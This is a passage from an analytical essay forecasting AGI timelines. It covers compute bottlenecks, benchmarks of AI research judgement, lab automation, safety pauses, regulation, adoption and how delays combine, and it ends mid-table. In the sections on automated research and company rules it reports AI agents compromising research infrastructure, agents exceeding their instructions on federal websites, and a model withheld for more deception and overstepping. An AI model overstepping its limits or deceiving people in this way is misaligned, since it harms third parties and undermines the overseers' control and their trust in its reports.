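The first and last rows of the table come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests they could easily substitute one for the other, with a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such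 experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both are based on 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

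Anthropic's recent progress provides a more direct test. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and attributed most of the change to AI. That is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero but consistent with a σ of 0.5, which in the table allows output to double before the lack of chips stops it.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

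A company short of chips can still speed up its research by wasting less computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can do this. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a model on, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip per attempt. A separate AI wrote the code, so the test measured how well the participants chose experiments and interpreted the results. A model would score 2 if it took 20 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40.

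Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Frontier scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this carried over to real laboratories, better judgement would be worth more than doubling the supply of chips.

It may not carry over fully. These problems had quick, reliable scores, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the models' results fell by about half. The people who did best checked how much results varied by chance, while one of the best models rarely repeated an experiment. Progress in the models' final scores, ignoring how quickly they reached them, has also not accelerated.

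None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most combined or tuned known methods. But the human submissions contained no inventions either, so this doesn't show that people are more original. Forty hours on one chip may favour known methods.

A researcher who could predict a result would not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, models will close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. That is too slow to remove the need for experiments before a chip shortage begins in 2028.

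Choosing which problem to work on looks harder for AI. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked six models to propose experiments based on seven recent papers. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' favourites matched the judges' more often than random picks would, but there was no clear evidence that they did so more often than the experiment each model wrote first.

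*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that people later published. The AI proposals matched human choices poorly, and performance levelled off well below the human standard even with groups of AI agents up to 17 times larger. Agreement with other researchers is a questionable measure of good judgement, since an unfashionable idea may be the best one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more copies of the same model will produce ever better ideas.

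### Why the AI Futures Project expects a large acceleration

In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI has automated coding, research judgement becomes the main source of progress, because experiments are scarce and better judgement gets more out of each one. The group guesses that the best human researchers have about four times the judgement of typical ones, so AI could help a lot even before it surpasses the best people. If judgement improves quickly enough as models get better, that alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

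Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into this model and kept Kokotajlo's other estimates. The chance of such a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments, and the other two tests give reason to doubt that.

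They also applied their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If all research was automated, the loop could sustain itself for most plausible values of the other inputs. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only under optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. So whether the loop sustains itself depends about as much on whether a company still needs human researchers as on how good its AI is.

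In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected its model, which had left out training time. A new algorithm doesn't improve an AI until the company has trained a model with it. Suppose this adds two months to every doubling in the earlier example where *r* is 2. Five doublings would then take 27 months instead of 17, and no doubling could take less than two months. Companies can do other research during a training run, so the real delay is probably shorter. The correction made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead went further, giving a 25% chance that unknown steps, which have to happen one after another, would stretch the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI to at least six months.

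### What the laboratories have automated

In October 2025, OpenAI publicly set two targets that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called plausible: "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first target, the intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the assessment itself, and its published data show that the system needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. The second target is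 due in 15 months, and OpenAI reports strong progress towards it.

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers also ran more experiments each than ever before, though the company had more chips too. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

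Anthropic seems to be at a similar stage. Its *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but not yet having a system that can build its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite its tests of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

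AI has therefore automated much of the labour in AI research but rather little of the work of setting its direction. That doesn't yet show that a loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself.

### Which delays would shrink?

AI is most likely to speed up coding and tuning, because it already does much of both. Once somebody has found a better approach, AI should shorten the one to three years of engineering needed to bring that approach into full use. It should also help with continual learning, now that it has benchmarks to work toward.

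Faster research could cancel much of the delay from a shortage of chips. Effective compute grows about elevenfold a year by Genewein and colleagues' figures, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that factor would rise to nine. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips would still contribute a factor of 1.5, so effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year, slightly faster than before.

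The calculation is too optimistic if Erdil is right that software advances depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If a lack of chips held companies to the lower rate, AI that doubled the pace of progress would raise it to 2.25-fold a year. Together with better chips, that would make effective compute grow 3.4-fold a year, about half the usual pace. For a milestone due at the start of 2030, the one-to-two-year delay from scarce chips might disappear under the original calculation, but a good part of it would remain at the lower rate. The help from AI also has to arrive before growth in computing power slows.

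AI's effect on the search for a new paradigm is harder to judge. If AI doubled the rate of advances as big as the transformer, the chance of at least one within three years would rise from 28% to 49%. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make it plausible that AI could help once somebody has stated the problem precisely, but tests of research judgement give little sign that it can yet find the right problem.

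Other delays would barely change. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, however good the software is. AI could design better chips and eventually speed up construction, which is partly why Lifland shortens his forecast of the period after the Automated Coder. But that help would come late for factories needed in 2028. Drug trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Driverless cars have to encounter unusual situations on real roads, although simulations can supply some of them.

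Automated research can also cause delays. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and other models used about 85% of the computing time this freed. The company says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself. It has promised to slow down or stop if its safety work falls behind.

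## Could governments or slow adoption add years?

In July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its development for safety reasons for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, committed it to pausing development of any model that posed a "Critical" risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might be good enough at cyberattacks to pose such a risk. Company rules, laws and treaties can all delay a milestone in this way, even when researchers know how to reach it. Slow adoption, by contrast, delays AI's effects on the world more than AI itself.

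### What companies' own rules have cost so far

Some of OpenAI's training stopped for longer than the two-week pause in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one large reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August. If that run stopped with the others on 20 July, it was paused for about five and a half weeks.

On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

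Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that tests showed the model deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

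The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That was 50 days after the cancellation and two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on when in October that release was due. OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it didn't have to repeat the pretraining. The true delay could be longer, because without the problems OpenAI might have had something better ready by November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

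Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even if it covered everything OpenAI runs, the one-time delay would be only about a month and a half, because OpenAI's compute has been doubling every six months.

A company can delay a milestone only until a rival reaches it. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the milestone arrives three months later than it would have. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. It had promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

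### Which laws would change the pace?

A law slows research only if it takes away computing power, useful models or time. Most government measures from 2026 add reporting requirements instead.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). This puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord is voluntary, so an auditor that found a serious problem might be unable to make a company stop training.

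A proposed American framework goes a little further. Companies would have to submit new models to a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before releasing them. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The rule could therefore delay a release only until that deadline.

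The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties affect how quickly European employers and banks adopt AI but have little effect on when a laboratory builds AGI.

The effect of a law also depends on the milestone. The Automated Coder milestone depends on what the leading company uses internally, so a ban on selling a model would not delay it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so the same ban would delay AGI under that definition for as long as the ban lasted.

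Requiring a licence to train models could slow AI development. Suppose a regulator takes a month to approve each new model, and a milestone is six models away. The law delays the milestone by about a month if companies can build the next model while they wait, but could delay it by six months if they can't use a model in their research until the regulator approves it.

Limits on computing power would cause longer delays. If governments froze the amount of computing power used for training and algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, three years of progress would take about six and a half years, by Genewein and colleagues' figures.

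### How much time one country could gain

The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, describes four rules that the American government could impose:

| Rule | How it slows research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may use their computing power only to serve customers | They can stockpile data for later training |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable | Some safety research also makes models more capable |
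| Older models only | Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Companies must keep the chance of a catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will press for low ones |

The group is confident that strict rules would be worthwhile from about when the Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether to start sooner. Rules that start then can delay only what comes after the Automated Coder.

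A model by the economist Li Gan gives an idea of how much. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI with this equation:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(share of compute used for research × total compute)

Productivity rises tenfold over the period as better models help with the research, and total compute doubles every six months. If half of all compute goes to research, the period lasts 18 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that its rule on shares would leave research with the equivalent of 10%. Companies may use 5% openly, and another 5% comes from safety research that also makes models more capable. At 10%, Gan's equation gives a period of 28 months, so the rule adds ten months.

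One country acting alone probably couldn't delay transformative AI by much more than a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of China's. If the American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. After that, a longer American pause would change who built transformative AI first but wouldn't delay it much further.

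### Plan A and the limits of an agreement

The United States and China could add more years by acting together. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, they reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Under the agreement, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

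*AI 2040*, the post in which the AI Futures Project introduced the scenario, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group also considered a complete and permanent pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that somebody might secretly build superintelligence before then.

One reader objected that Plan A assumes political leaders will have accepted by 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence. The reader thought a government alarmed by AI would be more likely to take over the AI companies. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI's dangers, but that is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

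Even if the two countries signed an agreement, it might not last. Gan's model starts with both countries pausing while the weaker one is six months behind. If the weaker country secretly resumed research, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the stronger one had stopped, which would give the stronger country that long to discover the cheating and respond.

But both countries keep installing chips during the pause to serve customers, and a government could divert those chips to secret research. After two years, the weaker country would need less than six months to catch up. As that time shrinks, inspectors would have to find a secret project sooner, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than one of the countries gains from the agreement, and that country no longer has a reason to take part. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months, when the time needed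 to catch up falls below 6.9 months.

| Version of the agreement | How long both countries gain from it |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Not even at the start |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the reason the pause ends is convincing. A treaty that also limited the supply of new chips would probably last longer.

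Growth in computing power also means that a pause delays progress by less than its own length. If a two-year pause began when the Automated Coder arrived, companies would have 16 times as much computing power when it ended. By Gan's equation, they would then reach top-expert-dominating AI in six and a half months instead of 18, so the pause would have delayed it by about 12 and a half months.

Without an agreement between the United States and China, it is reasonable to allow a few months for deliberate slowing, or about a year if the United States passes a strict law. Neither government did anything in 2026 that makes a ten-year delay look likely.

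### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing methods, developing products and spreading those products through the economy. They expect the last step to take decades because it depends on how fast people and organisations change.

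Their main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also required new training and management. The whole change took about 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases the doctor already knew about.

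Ege Erdil reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from economic data. His median estimate for when remote work would be fully automated was about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten. One of his reasons is Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do effortlessly, such as seeing and moving, are much harder for computers than arithmetic. Brains had hundreds of millions of years to evolve to see and move efficiently, but almost no time to evolve to do arithmetic well. Erdil pointed out that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the longer tasks that agents do. He expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it took on the harder parts of a job.

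He also thought that rapid growth would require investing in chips, factories, data and other equipment all at once. By the estimate he used, jobs that people can do from home account for only 46% of American wages. Most of the rest goes to people who have to be present, often because the work is physical, and AI would need robots to replace many of them.

He based his 20-year estimate partly on AI revenue. He valued the world's remote work at about $20 trillion a year and asked when AI revenue would reach that level. At Nvidia's past growth rate, it would take seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after the dotcom crash. One reader objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they gain from it.

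The revenue of AI developers is a better guide, and for OpenAI and Anthropic together it had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. The table supposes that this doubles in the following six months. In the last column, growth then slows by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil expected:

| Price of AI's work | Revenue at full automation | If growth stays constant | If growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
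| Same as human wages | $20 trillion | Mid-2030 | About 2043 |
| A tenth of human wages | $2 trillion | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |

Erdil's original date is therefore still consistent with the growth of 2026 if AI's work costs as much as a person's. If AI's work is much cheaper, as competition between developers suggests, the same method gives a date more than ten years earlier. Recent prices are also evidence against his view that AI will lose its cost advantage on harder work. Rojas reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost.

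People who expect faster adoption reply that AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. Each week, 1.2 billion people already use ChatGPT on devices they own. Employers would also have little to reorganise for Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", since they could give it the same accounts and instructions as a new employee. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that don't.

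### What employers' figures show

Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. This mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly, but it also shows that adoption can be quick where the work suits AI.

The figures for individual workers are similar. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day, so most of those who use it have not yet made it part of their daily work.

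Profit data supports the case for slow adoption more clearly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Models became much more capable in that time, so a lack of capability probably wasn't what held back most of the other companies. Some of them may still be paying to reorganise, which would reduce profits at first, as it did for factory owners who switched to electricity.

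US productivity is growing at an ordinary pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributes the latest upward revision partly to investment in AI. Spending on data centres raises output before anyone uses them to do more work, so this growth is weak evidence of adoption.

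The best evidence for fast adoption comes from employment, but it is weak. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with some 160 million workers. But employers can also reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The study attributes the gap to hires that companies never made and mentions AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could also explain much of it.

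These figures measure adoption of tools that people still have to supervise. They fit the slow side's account of the present better than the fast side's, but they can't show how quickly employers would adopt AI that needed no supervision.

### Early AGI and late transformation

A forecaster can consistently expect AGI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2040, because after one company builds a sufficiently capable system, millions of organisations still have to change what they do before AI becomes transformative. Todd's forecasts somewhat fit this pattern, with AGI perhaps arriving by 2030 but no large economic effects by now.

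The world could also transform well before superintelligence arrives. Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, but the scenario has only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI behind that change would be no better than top human experts.

Some of the work that slows AI adoption, such as redesigning a company, retraining its staff and connecting its old software, is mostly cognitive, so AGI could do it by definition. The 40 years that electrification took are therefore a poor guide to adoption after AGI, though a better one if AI stays just short of it. AGI would help less with building robots and power plants, running drug trials, or persuading legislators and customers to let machines do certain jobs. A gap of two to ten years between AGI and transformative AI seems reasonable, with the shorter end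 more likely if robots are already good and cheap when AGI arrives.

Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself by reducing the money available for research. If most companies still see no effect on their profits in 2028, investors may refuse to fund another doubling of data-centre spending. The delay would then come from a shortage of computing power, so a forecaster who has already allowed for that shortage should not count it again.

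## How do separate delays combine into one forecast?

Counting a delay twice, or adding delays that would run at the same time, makes the total too long. If engineers can't start on one obstacle until they have dealt with another, the two delays are in series and add up. If separate teams can work on both at once, the delays are in parallel, and only the longer one affects the date.

Some delays to AI add together, and others overlap. Somebody has to invent a new paradigm before engineers can make it reliable, so those delays add. Researchers can improve AI's memory while others build a chip factory, so a two-year delay from memory and a three-year delay from chips would hold AI back by three years in total. A ban on training large models would add to most technical delays, because researchers couldn't test much while it lasted.

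### A worked example

Suppose that AGI is three years away if nothing holds it up, and that three obstacles may or may not turn out to exist. These numbers are made up:

| Possible obstacle | Chance that it exists | Delay if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory problem | 40% | 2 years |
| Need for a new paradigm | 30% | 5 years |
| Political slowdown | 20% | 3 years |

Suppose also that the obstacles are independent, so that finding one doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of no delay is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 34%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

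| Obstacles that exist | Chance | Years to AGI in series | Years to AGI in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 22.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Paradigm | 14.4% | 8 | 8 |
| Politics | 8.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and paradigm | 9.6% | 10 | 8 |
| Memory and politics | 5.6% | 8 | 6 |
| Paradigm and politics | 3.6% | 11 | 8 |
| All three | 2.4% | 13 | 8 |

If the delays run in series, the median arrival is five years from now. The mean delay is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.9 years, and there is a 16% chance that AGI takes ten years or more. If they run in parallel, the median is still five years, but the mean delay falls to 2.4 years and AGI always arrives within eight years. The truth is probably in between. If memory and paradigm research run side by side and a political slowdown stops both, the mean delay is 2.7 years and the chance of ten years or more is 6%.

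Each of the three obstacles probably doesn't exist, but there is a 66% chance that at least one does, so AGI in three years is the less likely outcome. Someone who considers the obstacles one at a time could miss this, dismiss all three, and forecast AGI in three years.

In the December 2024 exchange, one participant argued that most unforeseen roadblocks would only push AGI past three years. In this example, that is true of every obstacle alone and of every combination in parallel. Even in series, if something does delay AGI, the chance that it takes ten years or more is a little under a quarter. So the participant was right about "most", but the same person also called it "wildly optimistic" to hope for more than a decade. The overall chance in series is 16%, or about one in six, which is too high for that description.

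That 16% depends heavily on how long the longest obstacle lasts. If a new paradigm would take seven years instead of five, the chance of waiting at least ten years rises to 30%, whether the delays run in series or in parallel. A forecast of a decade or more therefore depends much more on having one long obstacle than on having many short ones.

Obstacles tackled in parallel can still add to the total delay when nobody knows how long each will take. If three projects each have an independent 50% chance of finishing by 2030, the chance that all three finish by then is only one in eight.

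### When one delay changes another

Growth in computing power will probably slow at some point between 2028 and 2031. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress slows in proportion to compute, so any work that an earlier delay has pushed past that point will take longer. Suppose research in the example runs at half speed after the third year. The memory problem then causes a delay of four years and the paradigm a delay of ten, while the political slowdown still causes a delay of three.

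Help from AI could instead shorten the delays. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that scaled-up versions of current systems might automate most AI research without human-level continual learning. He expected new paradigms to follow soon after. If research ran at double speed after the third year, the memory problem would cause a delay of one year and the paradigm a delay of two and a half.

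Obstacles can also share a cause. AI might have a memory problem because language models are the wrong approach, so that whenever AGI needs a new paradigm it has a memory problem too. In the table's third row, the two obstacles keep their chances of 40% and 30% but overlap in this way:

| Version of the example | No delay | Median arrival | Mean delay | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series, independent | 34% | 5 years | 2.9 years | 16% |
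| Parallel, independent | 34% | 5 years | 2.4 years | 0% |
| Series, memory problem whenever AGI needs a paradigm | 48% | 5 years | 2.9 years | 30% |
| Series, half speed after year three | 34% | 7 years | 5.2 years | 36% |
| Series, double speed after year three | 34% | 4 years | 1.8 years | 0% |

The overlap doesn't change the mean total delay, because the means of delays in series add even when the delays are related. But it makes both a three-year and a ten-year wait more likely, which gives some support to both the short and long timelines. If the new paradigm would also solve the memory problem, the two delays shouldn't be added.

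The change of speed matters more than anything else in the table, so a forecaster learns more by asking whether AI will start speeding up research before compute growth slows than by refining the odds of each obstacle. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions like this, such as how a timeline would change if investment were higher or lower.

### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

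The best-known attempt to combine many obstacles gives a far lower chance of AGI than most forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This includes physical work, so it is a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and listed ten things that all have to go right by 2043:

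| Step | Chance | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for it to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They greatly expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
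| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The steps are correlated. If researchers invent the algorithms, companies are more likely to build the chips, because AGI would make chips very valuable. The two authors allowed for this by having each percentage assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, and their figure for chips and power would be much lower without that assumption. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the question is whether they raised the later numbers enough.

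People tend to raise the probabilities of later steps too little when they assume that earlier steps succeeded. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast or generally slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. Each step then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances gives 8%. But each success is evidence of the fast world, so the chance should rise to 75% for the second step, 84% for the third and 89% for the fifth. The correct product is 30%, almost four times as high. With ten such steps, it would be nearly thirty times as high.

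There is some evidence that people's answers to such questions share a cause. When several reviewers gave probabilities for each step of a separate argument about AI takeover, those who gave a high number for one step usually gave high numbers for the others. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps, 13 were positive. But there were few reviewers, and the pairs weren't independent of one another.

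A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the paper's method because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, if algorithms turn out far more efficient than the brain, cheap AGI doesn't need such good chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 3% when the right answer is 50%.

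An author answered that conditional probabilities deal with this too, and the commenter conceded that part of the criticism was unfair, since the cost estimate does consider software and hardware together. But conditional probabilities don't help if the list leaves out a whole route to the goal, as it does in the second step. The commenter pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years, so AI that learned no faster could still learn them before 2043, especially if thousands of copies practised at once. The author replied that copies help less when practice has to happen in the real world, as with self-driving cars, and that AGI invented in 2038 would have little time left to learn.

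The same author couldn't imagine AI learning to be a great swimming instructor by practising on children, but he suggested that it could first become excellent at AI research and then use what it learned there to master teaching. If each of the five technical steps had an even chance of a workaround like this when the main route failed, their probabilities would rise to 80%, 70%, 58%, 80% and 73%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 7%.

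The last five steps have a different weakness because they ignore how long a delay lasts. A war over Taiwan might delay AI by two to five years, which would prevent AGI by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have arrived after about 2038. A war can count as a failure only if it delays AGI past the deadline, and a 30% chance of such a war seems high. In the earlier worked example, multiplying the chances of avoiding each obstacle gives a 34% chance of AGI within three years. In the other 66% of cases, AGI still arrives, but two to ten years late.

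Even with perfect estimates for a given list, the number of steps strongly affects the forecasts people make with this method. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. To conclude that AGI is as likely as not, a forecaster has to give the ten steps an average of about 93%, which feels reckless for any one of them. The author counted it in the paper's favour that the small result came from "our uncertainty about the future". But multiplying has turned modest doubt about each step into 99.6% confidence that AGI won't arrive. Someone could list ten approaches to AGI, give each a 60% chance of failing, multiply those chances, and be about as confident that AGI will arrive.

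A detailed scenario has the same property. Lifland said in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work through the future in detail even if a particular detail is unlikely. Multiplying the chances of everything in that scenario would give a number close to zero. That is a fair estimate of the chance that the exact story happens, but it is far too low as an estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by the scenario's date.

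The 2023 estimate of 0.4% now looks much too low. Interpolating between the dates given by LEAP's experts puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at about one in four. Their definition of AGI excludes physical work, but removing the step about robots from the 2023 estimate raises it only to 0.7%. The low cost of AI's research judgement in TasteVal suggests that the lowest number in the list, 16% for running costs, is also too low now for cognitive work.

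The list is still useful because readers can see which number they disagree with. Nobody knows how often forecasts made this way are too low. Sarma and colleagues note that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to check how well any of its methods work.

### Allowing for obstacles that nobody has listed

A list of obstacles can also leave some out. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown obstacles, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

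The size of this cut is easier to judge if it is expressed as a single hidden obstacle. Suppose there is a chance *q* that something missing from the model holds up the Automated Coder until after 2035:

adjusted chance = model's chance × (1 − *q*)

The 2030 figures give a *q* of 14% and the 2035 figures give 11%, so Halstead in effect allowed a one-in-eight chance of a long, unforeseen delay. This lowers the probability of arrival by each date by only ten percentage points, but it doubles the probability of arrival after 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

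Lifland made a larger adjustment in December 2025. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. The group had just learned how large such mistakes can be. With Lifland's settings, correcting its April 2025 model had moved the date of a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, about five years later:

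| Correction | Added delay |
|---|---|
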